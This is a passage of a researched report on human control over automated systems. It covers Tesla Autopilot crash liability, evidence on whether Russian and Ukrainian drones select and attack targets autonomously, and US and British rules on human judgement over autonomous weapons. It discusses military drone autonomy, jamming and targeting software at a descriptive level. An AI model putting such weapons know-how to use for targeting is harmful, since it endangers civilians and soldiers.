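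By contrast, the NTSB found that the driver in a crash two months earlier in Katy, Texas, had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Early reports had said that the car was using driver assistance.

The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special crash investigations involving Tesla's driver assistance since 2016. Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026) reports three more deadly crashes in which federal filings record the software as engaged. Much of the detail in those filings is redacted, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a crash resembles the one in New Jersey or the one in Katy.

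### What juries have decided

In 2023, Tesla won the first US trial over a death that plaintiffs blamed on Autopilot, held in California. Micah Lee's Model 3 had left a freeway, hit a tree and caught fire. Survivors of the crash blamed a defect in Autopilot. Tesla replied that Lee had been drinking and that there was no evidence he had switched Autopilot on, Fortune (2023) reported. Because Tesla disputed that Autopilot was on, the verdict offers little guidance on how to divide blame when it is.

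The Benavides case dealt with that question directly. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

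Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The appeal could still change the result. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the award or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, as 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports. That limit would reduce them to about $128 million.

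### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a highly automated system fails, the blame often falls on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, she argued, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

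One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They stalled the aircraft, and much of the public discussion focused on their errors. Because of automation, they also had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, the situation Bainbridge had described.

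After a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, the NTSB found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but it also faulted Uber for doing too little to guard against automation complacency. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Tesla replies that its drivers are not helpless, because they choose to switch the system on, accept the duty to watch, and can switch it off whenever they like. This is a good answer in some cases. The driver in Katy overrode the software, and McGee decided to look for his phone in a moving car. As with drunk driving, a driver can be blamed for that earlier choice.

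But people who choose to use a system are fully responsible for its failures only if they understand what that choice involves. A name like "Full Self-Driving" doesn't help them understand it. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports that in August 2026 Tesla was asking an appeals court to break up a class action by buyers who say the company misled them about what their cars could do. Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to NHTSA that Tesla's claims about the system's safety may affect how drivers use it. Drivers also can't switch the system off in time when a mistake develops in one second.

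Drivers may accept the blame anyway. In the simulator study by George and colleagues, drivers gave high ratings for feeling responsible under both steering arrangements, even though the software was designed to fail. Being told beforehand that they were responsible seems to have been enough to make them feel that way.

The Miami jury's division of blame fits this evidence better than either side's position. The jury held McGee mainly responsible because he looked away, but it did not accept his inattention as a complete defence for the company that designed the system he was supposed to supervise.

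### Compared with a car that has no driver

A supervising driver has more control than a robotaxi passenger. A driver who is watching closely can brake for a lorry the software has missed, while a passenger in Tesla's Cybercab has no brake pedal. Drivers probably prevent many crashes this way, but these successes don't appear in crash reports.

The gap between nominal and real control may nevertheless be larger in the supervised car. Nobody expects a Cybercab passenger to prevent a collision, so Tesla is responsible for the driving. In a car with FSD, the law treats the driver as being in control for the entire trip, but the driver's actual ability to intervene depends on attention, speed and the kind of mistake the software makes. That ability may be nearly complete on a quiet street and close to zero when the car suddenly turns into an oncoming lane.

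A company that sells a supervised system can blame the driver when the car crashes, which a robotaxi operator cannot do. The seller may therefore have less reason to design the car around what people can really do. Verdicts like the one in Miami reduce this difference between the two kinds of company, if they survive appeal.

Measuring the gap would require knowing how often the software makes a dangerous mistake and how often the driver corrects it in time. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for some of the necessary data, including monthly mileage with FSD on and the time between an alert and the system handing over control.

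## Do drones in current wars choose and attack targets by themselves?

Unlike the driver of a supervised car, who can reach the brake, a drone pilot may sit 10 or 20 kilometres away and steer over a radio link that the enemy is trying to disrupt. Russia and Ukraine have both responded by having software on the drone carry out parts of the attack. In 2026, several news reports claimed that drones with such software had chosen their own targets and killed people. Whether those reports are right depends partly on the evidence and partly on which step of an attack is meant.

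### The steps of an attack

A drone attack involves navigating to the area, searching it, identifying what is there, selecting a target, approving the attack, guiding the weapon to the target and striking. The table shows whether a person or a machine usually does each step for four kinds of drone.

| Step | Piloted drone | Drone with terminal guidance | Loitering munition with a crew | Fully autonomous drone |
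|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Pilot | Pilot | Operator or autopilot | Software |
| Search | Pilot | Pilot | Crew, often using a second drone | Software |
| Identify | Pilot | Pilot | Crew | Software |
| Select | Pilot | Pilot, by locking on | Crew | Software |
| Approve | Pilot | Pilot, by locking on | Crew | Nobody |
| Guide | Pilot | Software | Operator, sometimes with software | Software |
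| Strike | Pilot | Software | Operator or software | Software |

The pilot of an ordinary attack drone watches its camera feed and flies it into the target, choosing the target and approving the attack in a single act. *Terminal guidance* automates only the end of the flight. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software tracks it through the camera and corrects the flight path until the drone hits it.

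A *loitering munition* is a flying bomb that can circle while its crew look for a target. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Russian crews use one called the Lancet. A reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, where the target is chosen, and the station sends the target's position and picture to the munition. Bondar calls this a human-in-the-loop arrangement.

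In the last column, "nobody" means that nobody approves the particular target. People still decide whether to launch the drone, where to send it and what kinds of objects its software should look for.

A weapon counts as autonomous only if its software selects the target, however far it flies unaided. In September 2019, 18 drones and seven cruise missiles hit Saudi oil facilities. *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, a 2020 Scientific American article by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, notes that each drone appears to have flown hundreds of kilometres to coordinates that people had programmed. On that account, people selected the targets and the software only steered the drones to them.

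### Weapons that never waited for approval

A landmine explodes when somebody steps on it, without anyone approving the target. Sea mines have worked in much the same way since the nineteenth century. The American CAPTOR mine, in service from 1979, detected a submarine by its sound and then released a torpedo to chase it. Ship defences such as the Phalanx date from about the same time.

The Israeli Harpy is closer to the drones now in the news. Its crew launch it before an air raid, and it cruises over an area searching for radar signals. Its software checks whether each signal is friendly or hostile, and the Harpy dives on enemy radars, which probably belong to anti-aircraft batteries.

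Sharkey, who helped found the campaign against autonomous weapons, does not count the Phalanx and similar guns as fully autonomous. They stay in one place, defend it, don't target humans, and fire only after people have switched them on in an emergency. The Harpy doesn't fit those conditions well, because it roams, attacks rather than defends, and targets radars, which have crews. Sharkey concedes that the distinction is subtle. The Harpy seems to meet the US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon, and it existed decades before the war in Ukraine.

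Anyone who says that autonomous weapons first killed in 2024 or 2026 must therefore mean something narrower, such as drones that recognise people or vehicles through a camera. That would still be an important change, because a farmer carrying a spade can look a lot like a soldier carrying a rifle, while few things other than a military radar transmit like one.

Piloted drones gave armies more control over the end of an attack than artillery had, because a gunner can't call back a shell, while a drone pilot can turn away at the last second if a child appears. Terminal guidance takes away some of that added control. Kramer (2026) reports in a New York Times story, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, that some experts want weapons to carry AI because ordinary bombs and shells can't detect what they will hit. The argument for adding AI is stronger for unguided bombs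 than for piloted drones, which already have someone watching.

### Why jamming favours software

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone uses, so that its receiver can't pick out the pilot's commands. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. Suppose the pilot is about 10 kilometres from the drone, and a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter is beside the target. When the drone is 5 kilometres from the target, the jammer's signal is (10/5)² = 4 times as strong as the pilot's. At 500 metres, it is (10/0.5)² = 400 times as strong. Radios can tolerate some noise, so the link may survive most of the flight and fail near the end. Hills and buildings can also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends.

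A drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. Software that stays locked on a target for 18 seconds is much easier to write than software that finds a target, which helps explain why terminal guidance spread first.

Jamming is also a reason to automate the earlier steps. If it disrupts satellite navigation, the drone has to find its way by other means, such as comparing the ground below with stored images. If the link to the pilot fails before the pilot has found a target, the drone can attack only if its software can search for and select one.

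Some drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which leaves the pilot in full control. Bondar notes that the cable adds weight and reduces the drone's payload and endurance. Jamming therefore makes autonomy attractive but not unavoidable. Autonomy is also attractive because of the danger to pilots, who Kramer reports have become prime targets.

Losing the link to a piloted drone usually ends the attack, so a drone without a person controlling it rarely hits anything. With terminal guidance, the drone continues its attack after the link fails. If a school bus then pulls up beside the marked vehicle, nobody can call the drone off. In the example above, the pilot cannot intervene for up to 18 seconds, and if a drone is built without a radio, nobody can intervene at any point during its flight.

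### What the two armies use in quantity

Russia's Molniya drone is a small aeroplane made of foam and plywood. Civilian engineers designed it in garages, and the state later paid for mass production. Early versions reportedly cost about $300 and those with better cameras and a satellite link cost about $5,000, compared with about $50,000 for a Lancet. Bondar writes that all mass-produced versions have basic AI functions.

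The simplest Molniya guidance follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without identifying whether it is a tank or a tractor. The operator chooses the target and locks on, but nothing on the drone checks that it is still following the same target when it hits. If another vehicle crosses in front of the target, the software may start following that one instead, and the operator can't correct it without a working link.

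Russian reports put the number of Molniya-2 launches in September 2025 at about 2,200, against roughly 400 for the Lancet. An army at war has reasons to exaggerate or conceal such numbers. The figures also don't show how many drones hit their targets or how often the software steered them.

It is hard to establish from outside whether Russia's Lancet drones choose and attack targets by themselves. One operator said in an interview that he can switch on a feature called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. The manufacturer, ZALA Aero, has credited Lancets with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human operator's. Another Russian company, Kronshtadt, had since 2021 promoted a combat aircraft that would direct a swarm of up to ten small drones, but Bondar found no public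 evidence that anyone has fielded such a swarm.

Ukraine also uses AI for parts of an attack. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* calls this use "partial in scope", with software helping to recognise and track targets and to navigate, including on the final approach. The study also says that Ukraine's military uses "autonomous systems" interchangeably with "unmanned systems". A Ukrainian announcement about thousands of autonomous systems may therefore refer mostly to remotely piloted drones.

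According to the best-known estimate, which comes from the same study, autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones needed for each hit falls from nearly seven to between one and two.

Software could produce an improvement that large without aiming better than people. Suppose a pilot with a working link hits three times out of four, but jamming breaks the link in four attacks out of five. The overall hit rate is then 0.2 × 0.75, or 15 per cent. Software that aimed as well as the pilot and didn't need the link would raise it to 75 per cent. So the figures may mostly measure resistance to jamming, and they don't show whether the drones hit the right people.

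UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* gives a higher figure, success rates "as high as 95%" for interceptor drones with AI assistance. This figure is a maximum, it comes from an outlet backed by the Ukrainian government, and the article gives no comparable figure for interceptors without AI. Interceptors also attack other aircraft in the sky, where there are few bystanders to confuse with the target.

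Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (September 2025) reported that Ukrainian drones had for the first time chosen for themselves "when and how" to attack. Software can handle timing and coordination after a person has selected the target, so the report is evidence that the drones worked together but does not establish that they chose what to hit.

### What the UN panel wrote about Libya

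The oldest well-known claim concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that can carry explosives. In 2021, a UN panel of experts that monitored the arms embargo on Libya wrote that retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar were "hunted down and remotely engaged" in 2020 by combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other loitering munitions. News outlets around the world ran headlines saying that a robot had killed a human without orders.

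The passage doesn't say that. The word "or" leaves open which weapon hit which convoy, and people pilot the larger combat drones. If anything, "remotely engaged" suggests a human operator. The panel then wrote that the autonomous systems were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, which describes what the weapons could do. A drone that can work without a link may still have had one during the attack, and a drone with terminal guidance also needs no link once its pilot has locked on to a target.

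The panel's passage also doesn't identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2, or an attack in which the drone was operating by itself. STM, the manufacturer, later said that the drone attacks only when an operator presses a button, but STM had a reputation to protect and had itself advertised the drone's autonomy. Sharkey's article, published shortly before the fighting, mentions Turkish plans to use autonomous Kargus in Syria, but those plans aren't evidence of what happened in Libya. An autonomous attack in Libya is possible, but the passage doesn't show that one took place.

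### "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist published an article headlined *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*. According to an Oxford Internet Institute notice with the same title (2026), the article was based on what a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry told the magazine about a test two years earlier, in which drones were set to destroy anything in a given area.

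UNITED24 Media names him as Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer. By his account, ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut with no connection to an operator and no video feed. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. People later flew other drones over the area and found that "a couple of soldiers, and one truck" had been hit.

If this happened as he describes, it was an autonomous attack by any reasonable definition, because people chose only where and when to launch it and software did everything else, including picking out human beings. That would go well beyond the Harpy, which looks for a radar signal.

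But UNITED24 Media called his statements the only evidence that soldiers had died in this way. He made them two years after the event, and his industry sells drones. The ten drones sent back no video, so nobody watched them strike. The inspection afterwards left other explanations possible, because the test took place near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town where artillery or piloted drones could also have hit the two soldiers and the truck. Records from the unit or wreckage beside the truck could settle the matter, but none has become public.

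Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that a reported test in Ukraine would, "if confirmed", be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat. That is true only if we exclude the earlier reports about Libya. The test was a single experiment, and Ukraine's defence ministry now prohibits fully autonomous operation.

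### The V2U

Ukrainian technicians have taken apart a Russian drone called the V2U. It carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms over 40 to 60 kilometres, and a petrol-powered version can fly more than 100 kilometres. It has a Jetson Orin on board, a small computer from the American company Nvidia. The computer reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available program that finds and labels objects in pictures.

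V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have stayed in touch with them. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication, so nobody could have steered them or called them off. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat.

The inference that the V2U selects targets is based on its missing modem, its recognition software and what people have seen the drones do. The missing modem alone can't prove it, because a cruise missile that flies to fixed coordinates also needs no modem.

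The most striking observation comes from a Ukrainian report that Bondar cites. According to the report, in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. Bondar treats this as a group selecting its target autonomously. But the V2Us that Ukraine recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the seven. The same behaviour in a group of the later drones would be much better evidence of autonomous selection.

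Bondar is more tentative about how V2Us coordinate. They have distinctive wing markings and fly at different heights, which might let each drone's camera recognise the others without a radio signal. She describes this as an inference that nobody can confirm.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case is from 6 July 2026, when a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer reports that people had programmed the drone to fly to that station. Once it was close, its software was to choose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks.

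Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's story by a Russian news outlet in exile, gives the reasons for calling the attack autonomous. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, stresses that investigators could read the recognition code because the Nvidia module was unencrypted. Ukrainian officials say they also found stored images of the terrain, used for navigation, and code showing what kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise.

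This is far stronger evidence than that from Libya or Chasiv Yar. The missing antennas make a pilot unlikely, and the code is evidence that the drone did not just fly to coordinates. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what the computers were. But nearly everything known about the code comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Meduza also notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the article.

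Even if every detail is right, it is unclear whether the software chose the target. It did if the target was a propane tank, but if the target was the petrol station, a person chose it before launch and the software only chose where on the site to hit. A drone that chose the tank itself would fit the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, but this one did much less than the drones Kokhanovskyy described, which supposedly searched an area and attacked whatever they saw. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

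No one has shown that either a person or the software selected the three people who died. The operators had aimed the drone at a station where civilians buy fuel. The Insider reports that it failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) describes the incident as leaving machines to determine what is a legitimate target. That description overstates the software's role and understates the role of the people who sent the drone.

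Bondar told the Times that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. In her April report, she had already mentioned "civilian casualties" from the V2U, but that term can also cover the wounded. Ukraine says that Russia has tested such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. According to Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine has also tested systems in Crimea that select targets. No deaths have been reported from those tests.

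### Why some researchers cannot name an example

The same month Bondar published her conclusion about the V2U, Hepworth and colleagues wrote that it was still "difficult to point to" a "successfully deployed example" of a fully autonomous weapon. They added that debate about such weapons has mostly been about what they might do in theory.

Much of this disagreement comes from wording. "Successfully" excludes a drone that hits the wrong wall, "deployed" may exclude an experiment, and "fully" excludes a weapon whose users chose the petrol station. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universally accepted test of whether a weapon is fully autonomous. Possible tests range from some so strict that they exclude even the Harpy to others loose enough to include a landmine.

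Sceptics are right that drones in current wars do not usually choose and attack targets by themselves. Meduza reports that the Russian and Ukrainian armies have so far used machine vision on a large scale only for the final stage of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target. McAuliffe (2026) wrote in September, in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, that a battlefield dominated by fully autonomous drones "has not yet arrived". Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* found that autonomous drones in the American military still need significant involvement from pilots.

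The V2Us without modems and the Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia are good evidence that Russia has sent out drones whose software makes the final choice of target, with nobody able to stop them. It is therefore now too strong to say that an example is "difficult to point to". Evidence that any drone has searched for people and killed them without approval is still weak.

In one respect, this is a decline in human control. In many attacks, people no longer directly control the last seconds, as they would with a piloted drone, and in a much smaller number they cannot intervene at all after launch. Nobody has published counts of these attacks from two different dates, so it is clearer that control has declined than how fast.

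### What general-purpose AI could add

The software in these drones recognises only the kinds of object that its developers trained it on, and it can't follow an instruction such as "stop the supply lorries, but leave any that are carrying wounded". A general-purpose AI model might be able to. In November 2026 the research institute GovAI examined that possibility in *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*.

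It found that general-purpose systems can't yet match human drone operators. Small models respond quickly but can't handle many complex battlefield decisions. Large models can reason about context, but they haven't been shown to do so reliably in changing conditions, and they are too slow for many tasks. A drone flying at 100 km/h moves 56 metres while a model takes two seconds to answer. That delay may be acceptable when choosing which road to search, but not when steering into a moving vehicle.

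Model size is another obstacle. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, but the Jetson modules that fit the V2U's circuit board have at most 16 gigabytes of memory. A bigger computer would need more power and leave less room for batteries and explosives. The model could instead run elsewhere and send its answers to the drone, but the enemy can jam that link, and jamming is why armies turned to autonomy. GovAI expects militaries to combine the two approaches, with the most sophisticated autonomy coming first from computers outside the drone and from small numbers of large, expensive aircraft, while cheap drones have simpler autonomy.

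GovAI forecasts that, if current trends continue, it will be at least one to three years before models as capable as today's best can fit on most drones. It notes that this forecast covers only when drones could physically carry such models. Making them fast and dependable enough for combat would need further progress.

Autonomous drones could arrive before this forecast comes true, because they may not need such a model. Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters, if his account is true, worked without one, and apparently so did the V2U. McAuliffe thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within the next few years. The two forecasts could both be right, in which case large numbers of drones would select targets with simple software before anyone can give them better judgement.

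GovAI expects militaries to field less reliable systems anyway, especially where mistakes matter less, such as on missions without weapons or in places without civilians. But Ukrainian air defence officials say Russia has tested its drones in a city, against petrol stations and recruitment centres.

Restricting the hardware has not prevented this. Nvidia's Jetson module costs a few hundred dollars, and resellers make it widely available even though Nvidia doesn't sell it in Russia. Bondar counted 705 AI-related components in recovered Russian drones and found that American companies had made 57 per cent of the processors. GovAI adds that the best models whose weights anyone can download come from China, so American companies can't control who adapts those for drones either.

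GovAI advises the US military to test whether autonomous systems meet human standards of decision-making under harsh conditions, and to prepare for the systems to improve quickly. It also recommends training and keeping a large number of drone pilots for the foreseeable future.

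## Do commanders and laws keep people in charge of autonomous weapons?

Nobody can correct a drone that has flown out of radio contact, but the people who launched it have already decided what its software should look for, where, for how long and under what rules. Whether those decisions keep them in charge depends on how tight the limits are and whether anyone enforces them.

### Control before launch

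A commander can restrict an autonomous weapon to one type of target, such as radar transmitters or tanks. She can also set the area it may search and the time after which it must land or disarm itself. Further rules might forbid attacks within 200 metres of a hospital, or require the drone to break off an attack when its software identifies the target with low confidence.

A hypothetical example shows how much these settings matter. A drone searches for military lorries, and its software mistakes one in every 1,000 civilian vehicles for a military lorry. It flies at 60 km/h and scans a strip 200 metres wide, so it covers 2 square kilometres in ten minutes. If the commander sends it over an empty field for that long and a single civilian car enters its view, the risk of a wrongful attack is one in 1,000.

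In a two-hour search of a town, the same drone scans 24 square kilometres. With 200 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, the software makes 4,800 checks. If there is no military lorry in the area and each check is independent, the chance that it picks out a civilian vehicle is 1 − 0.999^4,800, or more than 99 per cent. Cutting the search to ten minutes reduces the checks to 400 and the chance to 33 per cent.

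The commander's knowledge also goes out of date. A field that was empty on a reconnaissance video will probably still be empty ten minutes later, but in two hours a market may open or a school may send its pupils home. Wood and colleagues argue more generally that you can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, because the context and the limits on its use usually matter far more.

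A clock can enforce a limit on how long an autonomous weapon operates, and navigation software can enforce a limit on where it operates unless jamming disrupts the navigation. A limit on target type is less dependable because it relies on the software to recognize targets correctly, and the error rate may be higher in smoke or among decoys than on a test range.

### What makes approval real?

The other way to keep people in charge is to have someone approve each target. That person needs time to check the target, information that doesn't come only from the machine, and freedom to refuse.

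On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The British board of inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's identification signal was not working. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had little access to what other units could see. The army had trained them to react quickly and to trust the system.

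The board thought that if the crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the crew could not know that, and if the jet had been a missile, it might have killed them while they waited.

On 2 April, a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot had operated largely automatically, which suits a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles. If the software mistook just one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would raise about ten false alarms, more than the number of missiles the Patriots engaged. The board recommended giving operators more oversight of the system's main actions.

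These shootings show that trained people with the authority to refuse may have little chance of using that authority well, though they can't show how often crews approve a wrong target.

Human approval can also fail when it relies on outdated information. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran in 2026 that they had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Even an officer with an hour to review that strike could have approved it if the only source to check was the same database. The article adds that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war. That averages one every 86 seconds, but many officers work in parallel, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on each attack.

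Freedom to refuse is the hardest of the three to observe from outside. An army could test it by mixing known false targets into exercises and counting how many its crews reject. It could also check what happens to the careers of officers who often refuse.

### One supervisor and many drones

Armies want autonomy partly so that one person can supervise many drones, but every added drone leaves less time for each decision. If each of *n* drones needs a decision every *T* seconds, and a decision takes *s* seconds, the supervisor is busy for a fraction *ns*/*T* of the time.

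In a 2007 experiment, the engineers Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. With 16 missiles, people performed markedly worse and understood the situation less well. The results suggested that performance deteriorates once a supervisor is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

Suppose each drone finds a possible target every five minutes, a proper check takes 30 seconds, and a supervisor can spend 70% of their time on checks. One supervisor can then handle 0.7 × 300/30 = 7 drones. With 20 drones, the supervisor has at most 10.5 seconds for each check, about as long as Bode says air defence supervisors sometimes get.

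Later research looks more encouraging. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and colleagues studied urban field exercises in which one person managed a swarm of more than 100 drones and ground robots. The person's estimated workload often passed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time. However, these commanders mostly gave groups of robots tasks such as surveying a building. They did not have to judge whether each person or vehicle was a lawful target, and someone who can direct 100 drones may well be unable to check 100 attacks.

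### From control to command

If nobody can check every action of a swarm, an army can keep the swarm small or stop requiring the checks. Hepworth and colleagues prefer to change the requirement. They model their "meaningful human command" on *mission command*, a philosophy that has roots in the Prussian army and has been adopted by NATO. The commander states the purpose of an operation and the result she wants, sets the acceptable risk and the constraints, and lets her subordinates choose the method.

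The researchers use Australian military doctrine, which treats command as broader than control. Command includes responsibility, authority and accountability, while control concerns how subordinates carry out orders. A commander might tell a group of drones to disable the air defences in a valley before dawn and to stay a kilometre away from the village. She would remain accountable for the result even though she did not choose each radar to disable.

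One objection is that this lowers the standard, because mission command works because subordinates use their own judgement. A lieutenant ordered to destroy a bridge may see refugees crossing it, realise that her commander didn't know about them, and wait. She can refuse an unlawful order, and a court can punish her if she commits a crime. A drone that replaces her will wait for the refugees only if someone foresaw the situation and wrote software that can recognise it.

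Hepworth and colleagues concede part of this, judging that machines can satisfy several principles of mission command in some contexts but not in others.

Whether meaningful human command lowers the standard depends mainly on the limits that come with the order. An order to search an empty field for ten minutes leaves little for the machine to misjudge. An order to destroy the military lorries in a town is just as clear about the commander's intent, but the hypothetical drone would almost certainly attack a civilian vehicle. Any army that adopts the idea would need to require commanders to turn their intent into limits the machine can reliably follow, and to refuse to launch when they can't.

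### What the US directive requires

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. That version was still current in mid-August 2026, according to the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.)

The Department of War's directive requires designers to build these weapons so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Each weapon must be shown to work reliably under realistic conditions, and the people who authorise or operate it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The weapon must keep its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get input from an operator.

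The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but a person need not approve every strike. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States explained that the appropriate level can differ between weapons and situations. It said commanders can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the directive's 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

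A defence official nevertheless told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That is wrong if "in the loop" means that a person approves each attack, because the directive has rules for weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention. The phrase could mean only that a person decided to deploy the weapon, but that is true of nearly every weapon, including landmines.

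The main safeguard in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* is a pair of senior reviews, one before formal development begins and another before the military fields the weapon. Breaking Defense notes that the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive both in cases of urgent military need. Such a need is most likely to arise during a war. The directive also leaves out some weapons, including mines and unguided munitions, so it covers a drone that searches for tanks but not a landmine.

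### Policy changes in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive by early September. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, with concerns that the revision might speed up fielding, shorten testing or leave commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). Horowitz, now outside government, told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He thought Congress could help by writing the central role of human judgement into law.

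A defence bill from a Senate committee would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and would require reports to Congress on incidents with autonomous weapons. But it doesn't explain what that judgement involves, so it would give legal force to a phrase that armies can interpret loosely.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is reorganising to use more of these machines. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September Hegseth announced a command to bring together the military's drone operations. By December, its planners had near-term deadlines for setting it up, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

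British policy is about as flexible as American policy. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes a British defence publication of November 2024 that calls for "appropriate human oversight". It also quotes a broader policy that promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". These phrases don't require a person to approve each attack either. Ukraine's defence ministry has a stricter formal rule, which prohibits fully autonomous operation, but its former minister has described tests of systems that select targets.

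### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The United States also changed its policy towards AI suppliers in January 2026, when Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026) requiring them to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove its contract's restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

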